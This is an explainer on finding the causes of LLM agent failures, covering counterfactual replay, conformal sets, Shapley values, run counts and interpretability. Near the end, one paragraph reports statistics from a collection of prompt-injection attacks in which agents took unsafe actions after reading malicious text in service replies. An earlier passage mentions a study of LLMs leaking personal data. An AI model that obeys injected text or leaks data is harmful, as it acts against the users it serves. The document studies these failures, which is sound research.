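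To keep the example simple, assume that the agent can only go wrong in its first step, and that a random number u between 0 and 1 decides this step. With the original query, the agent opens the till first if u is below 0.6. With the reworded query, it does so if u is below 0.2. The owner's question then takes three steps:

1. Infer the hidden circumstances, which researchers call abduction. The agent opened the till first on Friday, so u was below 0.6.
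2. Change the query and keep u as it was.
3. Predict the outcome. The agent would still have failed if u was below 0.2, and would have succeeded if u was between 0.2 and 0.6.

The rewording would therefore have prevented the failure with a probability of two thirds. This differs from the 80% success rate for a fresh run of the reworded query because that rate ignores what happened on Friday. If the software had recorded u, the owner could tell for certain whether the rewording would have prevented the failure. For example, it would have if u was 0.5 but not if u was 0.1.

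The answer also depends on the equations. A second agent could behave identically on the original query but, with the reworded one, open the till first if u is *above* 0.8. It would also fail 20% of the time on the reworded query, yet the rewording would have prevented every one of its original failures. Reruns can't distinguish the two agents. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete et al., 2024) makes this point about language models, and *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) proves that even unlimited data from ordinary runs alone cannot settle such questions.

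### Keeping a language model's luck the same

To replay a language model's random choice of each token, Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, use a sampling rule called Gumbel-max:

next token = the token v with the largest log P(v) + U(v)

P(v) is the model's probability for token v, and U(v) is random noise drawn from the Gumbel distribution. Replaying a run means computing new probabilities for the changed text and reusing the old noise. The rule switches from the original token to another only if the other has become more likely relative to it. For a choice between two tokens, this rules out agents like the second one above and gives the answer of two thirds.

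Other sampling rules produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals, so a tester who doesn't know how the model samples has to assume this rule. People who run their own model may not have to assume it. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, point out that the standard sampler in PyTorch, a widely used machine learning library, works this way.

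Even so, "the same luck" is a slightly artificial idea for long outputs, because the noise is tied to positions in the text. If the reworded query makes the agent write one extra word at the start, the noise that originally determined when to open the till now determines something else.

Small edits can also have large effects when all the noise stays the same. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then replayed it with the name changed to Maeve. The next sentence and a half was identical, but the captain lost everything in the original ending and got her lost love back in the new one. Replays therefore need trivial edits as a control, just as fresh runs do, because an extra space might also have prevented Friday's failure, as "precedes" did.

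### Adding the environment

An agent's outcome also depends on what its tools do. Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone (2026), in *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?*, published in January 2026, combine the replay of a language model with a simulation of its environment. "Intent" is their word for what the user asks for. They split an episode into four parts:

| Part | In their experiment | For the restaurant | Noise |
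|---|---|---|---|
| X, the query | A request to configure a mobile network | The waiter's query | |
| A, the actions | The configuration | The tool calls | U_A |
| Z, the feedback | Measured speeds and delays | The tools' replies | U_Z |
| Y, the report | A written summary | The agent's message to the owner | U_Y |

Their software generates U_A and U_Y itself, so it can store and reuse them. U_Z stands for unrecorded circumstances such as radio interference. To infer it, they run a simulator many times with known values of U_Z and train a neural network to estimate U_Z from the actions and the feedback. The method then gives the language model the changed query with the old U_A, runs the simulator on the resulting actions with the inferred U_Z, and has the language model write a new report with the old U_Y.

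Several sets of circumstances may explain the same feedback, an ambiguity that the survey *World Models* (2026) describes as inherent to abduction. Farzaneh and colleagues therefore draw U_Z repeatedly from the network's estimate. Each draw produces one candidate for the report the user would have received.

### How many candidates to keep

The full method, conformal counterfactual generation, uses three thresholds to build a set from these candidates. It adds a candidate if the candidate's quality score is high enough and it isn't too similar to the reports already in the set. It stops once the best score in the set reaches the third threshold.

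To choose the thresholds, the tester needs calibration episodes for which the true counterfactual report is available. A set "misses" if none of its reports is an acceptable match for the true one. If R is the share of future episodes in which the chosen thresholds would miss, the guarantee is:

P(R ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

The tester picks both ε, the tolerated share of misses, and δ, the risk that the calibration data happen to be misleading. For each combination of thresholds, the method counts the misses N in n calibration episodes and computes the probability of so few misses if the true share were ε:

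p = Σ C(n, k) ε^k (1 − ε)^(n−k), summed from k = 0 to N

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k episodes out of n. A combination passes if p is small enough. With 150 episodes, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, a combination tested on its own passes if it misses at most eight times. Testing many combinations requires a stricter cutoff. If none passes, the method returns no set.

The guarantee holds even if the simulator is inaccurate, though a poor simulator makes the method draw more candidates or give up. It does require new episodes and edits to be statistically similar to the calibration ones, and it is only as meaningful as the procedure that decides what counts as an acceptable match.

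### The wireless-network experiment

The agent in the experiment was Llama 3 8B-Instruct, a small, old model. A user asked it to set up a 5G base station, and it chose the number of connected devices, the traffic per device, the length of the test and the scheduler (the rule for sharing capacity between devices). GPT-4 wrote 300 requests and an edited version of each. A detailed network emulator stood in for the real network, and a simplified version of the emulator served as the simulator.

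Farzaneh and colleagues got the true counterfactual by rerunning the emulator on the edited request with the same random seed. They compared three predictions with it on 100 test cases:

| | Counterfactual generation | Fresh run, "real" network | Fresh run, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error, speed | 0.15 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Average error, delay | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Report closest to the true one, according to GPT-4 | 92% | 8% | 0% |

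Plain re-execution did worse even though it used the more accurate network, because each fresh run had different interference and traffic. The errors in speed and delay are better evidence than GPT-4's judgments, because GPT-4 also judged the structure of the reports. If the true report was also written with the old U_Y, similar phrasing could have helped counterfactual generation win.

Farzaneh and colleagues evaluated the sets of reports over 50 random splits, using half the episodes for calibration and half for testing. The share of misses closely followed the chosen ε. Drawing a fixed number of candidates, from one to ten, either missed too often or was more cautious than necessary. At the same average set size, the calibrated method also drew fewer unnecessary candidates. They call the sets small but don't report how set size changes with ε, which a user would need to know to judge how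 informative the sets are.

The additional tests used ε = 0.5, which allowed the set to lack an acceptable report up to half the time. With 5 to 100 calibration episodes, the miss rate stayed just below this limit, and adding episodes mainly reduced the number of candidates needed. More realistic simulators reduced the errors in speed and delay, though the gains levelled off.

The calibration data are the weakest part of the method outside the laboratory, because collecting them requires repeating an episode with a different request. This is possible in an emulator but not in a real network or restaurant. The guarantee would apply to real episodes only to the extent that the emulated ones resemble them.

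### From predicted reports to causes

Farzaneh and colleagues' definition of an edit includes different phrasings of the same goal, so the method could in principle test whether wording caused a failure. But all their test edits changed what the user asked for, for example from five devices to eight. The experiment therefore shows that the method can predict the result of a different task, but not that it can identify word choice or sentence structure as the cause of a failure.

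It also compares the agent's reports rather than its plans. Two reports on the restaurant's evening might read almost the same even if the agent opened the till too early in only one of the runs. To explain a planning failure, the tester should apply the oracle to the replayed tool calls and accept a candidate as a match only if it gets the same verdict as the true counterfactual.

PDoctor's mock tools always return the same confirmation, so the tester wouldn't need a simulator or a set of candidate plans. Replaying the agent with the reworded query and the recorded noise would give one plan, which is either valid or invalid. With real tools, the set might contain both valid and invalid plans, in which case the owner still wouldn't know whether the rewording would have led to a valid plan.

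Farzaneh and colleagues' agent also chooses its whole configuration before it gets any feedback. They leave multi-turn interactions to future work. An agent that reads a reply after each tool call would need a simulated reply at every step, and an early error in the simulation could change all the later actions.

### Missing information in commercial interfaces

To replay an episode with a rephrased query, the tester needs the sampling noise, the model's token probabilities for the new query and an adequate simulator of the tools. Farzaneh and colleagues write that the agent's internal operation is typically accessible. This was true of their own copy of Llama, but a tester with only black-box access can see neither the noise nor the probabilities.

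Ravfogel and colleagues can infer random noise that would have produced a given text, but they need the model's logits, the raw scores from which it computes token probabilities. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses a second language model as a stand-in when the original process is hidden. For a closed agent, this would show how the stand-in would have responded to a different phrasing with the same noise, which is weak evidence about the agent itself.

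At temperature zero, there is no sampling noise to recover, so running the reworded query once comes close to replaying the original run with only the wording changed, if the tools behave as they did in that run. The match may not be exact, because some run-to-run variation remains.

The provider of a closed model could offer replays without revealing its weights. Chatzi and colleagues' method only has to store the state of the random number generator for each token, which takes little memory. The restaurant would still have to log or simulate its own tools.

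### One user's failure and the average episode

Even if the restaurant had everything it needed, a set with 90% coverage would not have a 90% chance of containing the right answer for Friday, because the guarantee averages over all kinds of episodes. If one episode in ten ends in failure, the sets could miss the right answer in every failed episode and still reach 90% coverage. Calibrating only on failed episodes would solve this problem, but the average would still mix quiet evenings with busy ones like Friday.

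Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* that exact guarantees for individual cases are impossible without assumptions about the distribution of the data. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) adds that when cases vary continuously, a method valid for every distribution has to return trivial sets. For the waiter's query, a trivial set would be all 24 possible orders, which would certainly include the right one but would be useless to the owner.

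A large and varied set is a sign that the counterfactual is uncertain. The result may depend on circumstances missing from Friday's log, or the simulator may be poor. The share of successful plans in the set isn't a probability of success, because the method drops similar candidates, so nine near-identical successes might count only once, the same as a single failure. A small set doesn't prove that the answer is certain, since a bad simulator can produce the same wrong answer every time.

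### Choosing a wording for next time

Most developers don't need this counterfactual analysis. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) distinguishes deciding what to do from asking what caused a past event, and argues that only the second requires counterfactuals. If the reworded query fails in 20% of runs and the original in 60%, the owner should use the reworded one, whether or not it would have prevented Friday evening's failure. New runs are enough to show which query fails less often, as long as they represent the conditions in which the restaurant will use the agent.

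People who control the sampler can make even this comparison with fewer runs by reusing the noise. Corvelo Benz and colleagues compared different models with shared noise and needed up to 75% fewer samples to reach the same conclusions. In the example with the single number u, sharing it between the two wordings would reduce the variance of the estimated effect from 0.40/n to 0.24/n for n pairs of runs, so the tester would need 40% fewer pairs. The reduction would probably be smaller for long runs, because the two versions soon diverge.

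The cause of a single past failure matters when someone has to pay for it or take responsibility. Dawid and Musio's example is a lawsuit by more than three thousand women who claimed that the drug Lipitor had given them diabetes. The court asked whether the drug can cause diabetes, and separately whether it had done so in two selected cases.

Failure probabilities can sometimes answer this kind of question too. Tian and Pearl show that if an exposure more than doubles the risk, it is more likely than not to have been necessary for the harm, provided nothing else distorts the comparison. The original wording triples the waiter's risk of failure, so it meets this standard if the test runs reflect Friday's conditions, including the same version of the model.

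## What tests from outside the model cannot establish

By running the original and reworded versions of the waiter's query enough times, a tester can learn how much the rewording helps. Those runs don't show whether it would help with a longer list of requirements, or why it helps. Better experiments can show how far the result extends, but explaining it from outside the model is much harder.

### Causes that act together

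Imagine that the tester writes the query in plain or odd wording, and with three or six requirements. These failure probabilities are invented:

| | Three requirements | Six requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Plain wording | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Odd wording | 0.15 | 0.80 |

Odd wording adds 0.05 to the failure probability when there are three requirements and 0.50 when there are six. A tester who tried odd wording only on the query with three requirements would conclude that wording hardly matters.

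The two causes interact, meaning their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), which studies combinations of format, persona and urgency in coding prompts, measures an interaction as the actual result minus the baseline and each separate effect. Here the interaction is 0.80 − (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.20) = 0.45.

We should expect some interaction, because six requirements give the agent more to get wrong. If handling six were like handling three twice, the failure probability would be 1 − 0.90² = 0.19 with plain wording and 1 − 0.85² = 0.28 with odd wording. The invented figure of 0.80 is far higher, so odd wording would have to do extra harm in the longer query.

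PDoctor would miss this because it looks for a single cause. On the query with odd wording and six requirements, switching to plain wording lowers the failure probability by 0.50, and halving the requirements lowers it by 0.65. Each change appears to remove most of the problem, but the two reductions add up to 1.15, which is more than the original 0.70 rise in failure probability. If a tester instead starts from the easy query and adds each feature separately, the two effects add up to only 0.25, well below 0.70. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023) gives the same warning about removing features of a prompt one at a time.

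The remedy is to test every combination. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) did this in a study of how LLMs leak personal data. Its four prompts named either a human or an AI agent as the recipient and asked for either plain text or JSON, a structured data format, while the privacy policy and personal data stayed the same. Two of these prompts are enough to measure the effect of changing either the recipient or the format while the other is fixed, but calculating how the two interact requires all four.

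Settings outside the query, such as temperature, can also affect the results. Bjarnason and colleagues found that one coding model solved 31.4% of tasks at temperature 1.0 but only 20.4% at zero, while another solved about 64% at both 0.2 and zero. The effect of rewording a query could also depend on the temperature.

### Dividing the blame with Shapley values

A developer may still want one number for each cause. Shapley values, which come from a method for sharing a payout among the players of a cooperative game, provide one. The tester adds the two causes in each possible order and averages what each contributes:

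| Order | Added by odd wording | Added by six requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Wording first | 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05 | 0.80 − 0.15 = 0.65 |
| Requirements first | 0.80 − 0.30 = 0.50 | 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.275 | 0.425 |

The two values split the whole rise of 0.70 without counting any of it twice, and they don't depend on which edit the tester made first.

But the division hides the interaction. Suppose the failure probabilities had been 0.10 with neither feature, 0.375 with odd wording, 0.525 with six requirements and 0.80 with both. The Shapley values would be the same, but odd wording would add 0.275 to the failure probability for both the short query and the long one. A developer who sees only the Shapley values can't tell whether to fix the wording everywhere or only in long requests.

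The value of 0.275 also weights short and long queries equally. If nine in ten of the restaurant's queries have three requirements, odd wording raises the failure probability by an average of 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.50 = 0.095, about a third of 0.275. The tester should therefore report the four failure probabilities along with the Shapley values.

TokenSHAP, Horovicz and Goldshmidt's method for scoring the words of a prompt, gives each word a single score that combines its separate effect with its interactions with other words. They claim that the method captures these interactions, but the score doesn't show them separately. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) covers related measures that also score combinations of features.

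Randomness is also a problem, because the guarantees of Shapley values assume a model that always gives the same output for the same input (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025, *llmSHAP*). Using failure probabilities as the payout avoids this in principle, because each version of the query has only one failure probability. But the tester has to estimate that probability, which takes many runs of the agent for each version.

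### Eighty-two runs for each version

A standard formula gives the approximate number of runs per version needed to tell two failure probabilities apart:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2p(1 − p) / d²

Here d is the difference between the two probabilities and p is their average. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists.

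| Failure probabilities | Runs per version |
|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.6 | 82 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 294 |
| 0.8 and 0.75 | 1,094 |

Testing many features makes false positives more likely. If a tester tries 20 edits that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 64%. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) warns that exploring its own data, which cover three models, five programming languages and 19 kinds of code flaw, without correcting for multiple tests would almost certainly turn up a significant result.

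The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests, prevents most of these false alarms. With 20 edits, it raises the number of runs needed for each version from 82 to about 157, so the original query and its 20 edited versions would take about 3,300 runs. Testing every combination of ten features, with 82 runs each, would take about 84,000 runs. *Shapley in Context* (2026) suggests grouping features when there are too many to analyse separately. The tester could first change all the verbs in a query together and test individual verbs only if this has an effect.

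The formula also assumes independent runs. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) argues that repeated queries to the same version of a model are not fully independent, so a hundred runs may carry less information than a hundred independent ones. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, allow for a similar problem in an experiment they have designed but not run, with 864 runs per version spread over 144 tasks. Because runs on the same task tend to have similar results, they count these as only 400 to 550 independent runs, enough to detect differences of 8 to 10 percentage points. An earlier draft of their design gave 4 to 5 points, which they now say didn't follow from their formula.

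If the tester uses many queries instead of one, each query can serve as its own control. McNemar's test, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends for pass-or-fail results, counts only the queries whose two versions had different outcomes. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026) uses it to compare two modes of several coding agents, but notes that the test treats each outcome as fixed and doesn't measure how much a second run would differ, so the study repeats some of its experiments. Scores can vary widely between runs even when averaged over many tasks. In Bjarnason and colleagues' repeated runs, the gap between an agent's best and worst overall scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points.

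Testers need fewer runs if they change several features in one experiment. Suppose they run each of the four versions in the two-by-two example 41 times, for 164 runs. Half the runs have odd wording and half have plain wording, so testers can estimate the average effect of wording by comparing 82 runs with 82. The same runs give the average effect of the requirements. Testing the two features separately against one baseline, with 82 runs per version, would take 246 runs and would not measure the interaction. With 41 runs per version, the interaction of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.12, so testers would very probably detect it. Smaller interactions are harder to detect, because the standard error of the interaction is twice that of the average effects.

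If the tester has no good guess about which features matter, it makes sense to try many edits with a few runs each, then retest only the most promising ones with new runs.

### Runs that do not repeat the situation

More runs do not help if the two versions of the query face different conditions. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested how well software can recreate the conditions in the middle of a run. They saved snapshots of the environment at 24 points in a set of simulated tasks whose tools sometimes fail at random. A fixed script of the correct actions replaced the language model, so any difference after a restart had to come from the environment.

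They restored each snapshot, gave the random number generator the same seed (its starting value) as in the live run, and compared what happened next:

| Rate of tool failures | Snapshot alone | Snapshot and position in the random stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 9 of 24 diverged | 0 of 24 |
| 0.20 | 20 of 24 diverged | 0 of 24 |

The snapshots didn't record how many random numbers the live run had already used. After a restart, the generator was at a different point in its sequence, so the tools failed on different calls. Also restoring the generator's position removed every difference.

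Comparing restored runs with each other would not have revealed the problem, because the five copies of each snapshot all restarted from the same wrong point and agreed in all 24 cases. The final grade didn't reveal it either, since the script retried failed calls and always reached the same result. A language model might change its plan after an unexpected tool failure, but the experiment didn't include one, so we don't know how often this would change the outcome.

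They concern the agent's history, meaning what it has seen and done by the middle of a run. A tester who edits the user's query normally starts each run from the beginning and has no snapshot to restore. Two fresh runs with the same seed agreed in all 24 cases, so the missing position in the random stream is not a problem here. It would matter to the restaurant's owner only when replaying Friday's run from just before the agent opened the till.

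Each run also has to start in a clean environment. In a separate check using simulated apps, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that copying the original database files back had no effect unless they also cleared data the software kept in memory, and the software gave no error message. If this happened in a test of the waiter's query, runs of the reworded version might start with reservations left over from runs of the original.

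Using a single seed can also mislead. With the benchmark's default seed, the live runs at the 24 points had only four different patterns of tool failures. A hundred runs of the waiter's query with one seed might likewise all have the same unlucky pattern, and so be weak evidence of the failure probability under other conditions. Varying the seeds is better, because the comparison only requires testing both versions under the same range of conditions. Exact repetition is necessary only for finding out what would have happened in one particular episode.

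Exact repetition may be impossible with a commercial model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent requests to a hosted model with the same text and seed, and none of the four responses they could compare matched the original. On a server they controlled, all 34 responses matched. Four responses is a very small sample, but the result fits the run-to-run variation other researchers have found.

The best check is to compare the original query with itself. The tester divides runs of the unchanged query into two groups and treats one as if it were the edited version, with the same resets and alternation. A clear difference in failure rates means something is wrong with the procedure. For any explanation that relies on replay, Pakhomov and Nijkamp recommend a similar comparison between the live run and a restored run with an unedited history. The check won't detect small faults, though. With 82 runs per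 group and a failure probability of 0.6, the standard error of the difference is about 8 percentage points.

### Reading the record or running the agent again

A language model can read the record of a failed run and name the cause. This takes much less computation than running the agent hundreds of times, but the resulting label is based on a single run. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced the Who&When benchmark for this task. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) reports that the best methods on it find the decisive step only about 14% of the time.

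Newer models do better on other tests. *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem* tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 50 failures with very long records, and its first answers had an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 0.471. Repeatedly prompting it to look for evidence it hadn't examined raised this to 0.608. The same prompting raised GPT-5.5's score from 0.356 to 0.569, but prompts that only asked it to reconsider worked equally well.

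These scores measure agreement with people who labelled the same failures. Even perfect agreement would not show that the agent would have succeeded without the named cause. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that a label based on a finished record can't show whether something caused the failure or merely accompanied it. They cite an earlier catalogue of failures in multi-agent systems, where failed verification was also common in successful runs.

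Counting failures by label doesn't show which features cause them, because a common label can collect more failures even if it has no effect. In a collection of attacks on AI agents, Pakhomov and Nijkamp found that 84.9% of the unsafe actions followed malicious text in a reply from an online service, but 84.6% of the test cases used such replies. The rest of the unsafe actions followed text in local files or other local data. After adjusting for the type of attack and of unsafe behaviour, the odds of an unsafe action were 1.15 times as high for service replies as for local data, with a 95% interval of 0.63 to 2.02. PDoctor's counts of failures by profession have the same weakness.

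An executed intervention changes something and runs the agent again. In *CausalFlow*, Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues (2026) go through a failed run step by step. A language model proposes three small corrections to each step, and a program works out what would have followed. If any correction leads to success, the program marks that step as responsible for the failure. Bonagiri and colleagues report repairing 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

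Much of this evidence is weaker than it sounds. According to the description of the experiments, only the programming tasks were rerun, and a model predicted the outcomes of the others, although an appendix also lists the arithmetic tasks as executed. The programming tasks account for 201 of the 555 repairs, but their reported 523 successes and 488 failures add up to more than the 947 problems. People checked a sample of repairs on the two web-search benchmarks and found about nine in ten correct, so the predictions there were usually right.

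A successful correction also doesn't prove that the original step caused the failure. The model that wrote the corrections was given the right answer and told not to use it directly. Hiding the answer lowered the repair rate on one web-search benchmark by 21 percentage points, from a reported 21.9%. Allowing three attempts per step also makes it more likely that a correction succeeds by chance, as PDoctor's repeated edits do.

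Shah's method accounts for chance more carefully. It keeps the run unchanged up to a chosen step, has the same model make that decision again without any correction, and lets the agent continue. Repeating this many times gives an estimate, with a confidence interval, of how often the failure would still occur. But redoing an early step also redoes everything after it, so a harmless early step can seem important. Shah therefore blames the last step at which a new decision still clearly changes the outcome.

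That rule names a single step, so it gives the wrong answer when a failure requires two steps to go wrong together. For such cases, Shah calculates Shapley values for the steps. In one artificial example, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Those steps scored 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step scored about zero. The scores should have totaled 0.91. Shah tested the method only on artificial examples, where the true causes are known, so it's unclear how well it works on real agents.

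One of Shah's operations edits the text the agent has before a step. Applying it to the user's query before the first step is the same experiment as comparing two versions of the query.

Labels are still useful for deciding what to test. *DoVer* (2025) describes a system that reads the logs, proposes an explanation of the failure and checks it by intervening in the run. It turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes on two benchmarks, and confirmed or refuted most of its explanations. Similarly, if a model reads Friday's record and identifies the phrase "comes before" as the cause, the restaurant's owner can replace just that phrase and measure the failure probability, instead of testing every word.

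### An effect is not a mechanism

Suppose the agent fails on 60% of runs when the query says "comes before" and 20% when it says "precedes". The agent may misinterpret "comes before" when several requirements use it. Or it may interpret both phrases correctly but skip checking its plan after reading "comes before". Either could produce the difference of 40 percentage points.

Further tests can separate these explanations. If the agent misreads the phrase, it should also make mistakes when the tester shows it the requirements and asks which of two tasks comes first. If it fails to check the requirements, an instruction to check every one should remove most of the difference. Such tests can rule out particular explanations, but several internal processes will fit any limited set of results.

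Looking inside the model should help, but researchers who do this have similar difficulties. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) studied a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as it used live websites. At each step, the model had to choose from a list of the actions available on the page. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions, it chose something that wasn't on the list, often a search button that didn't exist.

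One way to explain such an error is activation patching, which copies internal signals from one run into another to find which ones change the behaviour. It works best with two inputs that differ in only one respect. To create such pairs, Aghzal and colleagues took steps where the model had chosen a valid action, removed that action from the list and ran the model again. They hoped the model would invent an action, but it did so in only 38% of cases.

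The later steps were not comparable either. At the next step, the original and edited runs chose the same action only 28% of the time, and the pages they had reached shared about half their words. Testers who edit a user's query have the same problem if they compare two runs step by step. They can avoid it by comparing failure probabilities instead, which doesn't require the runs to stay similar.

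The model could also get the same information from more than one place. When the researchers scrambled the internal signals for the action list, the model often kept its choice if it had already used the same page element at an earlier step. If a black-box tester deletes a sentence from a query and sees no effect, the model may still have used that sentence in the original query and, after the deletion, found the same information elsewhere in the prompt.

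Other internal methods had more success. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations could often predict an invented action before the model had written anything, with an AUC of 0.80. Pushing the activations in a direction found by such a classifier corrected 85% of invented actions but turned 7% of valid actions into invented ones. With the original mix of valid and invented actions, this would reduce the invented share from 32.6% to about 10%, though a valid action may still be the wrong one for the task. Both the prediction and the correction worked much less well after a small change to the list's format in the prompt. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that they can detect and often correct the error but only partly explain it.

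### Who needs the mechanism

The restaurant's owner doesn't need a full explanation to choose whichever wording fails less often in realistic tests, and couldn't repair the model's internals anyway. Even Aghzal and colleagues corrected most of the errors without a full explanation, which suggests that a developer with access to the weights can sometimes do without one too.

Knowing the mechanism matters more when someone has to predict how the agent will handle untested queries. If the agent misreads "comes before", other phrases with "comes" may be risky, but if it fails to check its plans, many more queries are at risk, and replacing one phrase will leave most of the danger in place. A company that trains models would want to know which explanation is right, because it could then fix the weakness once for all its customers.

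Tests from outside the model also have trouble ruling out rare failures. If a wrong plan could cause serious harm, a failure probability of one in 10,000 might still be too high. A tester would need about 30,000 runs without a failure to be 95% confident that the probability is below that level. Even then, the result would apply only to queries like those in the test. A reliable explanation of how the model plans could provide evidence that these runs can't.

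No such explanation exists yet for the agents in these experiments. The internal findings about Qwen depended on the format of the prompt, so a developer who changed the format would have to retest them, as with a result from outside the model. Users and most companies that build on someone else's model would probably do better to test the wording on the kinds of queries they expect, and to repeat the test when the model or the prompt changes.
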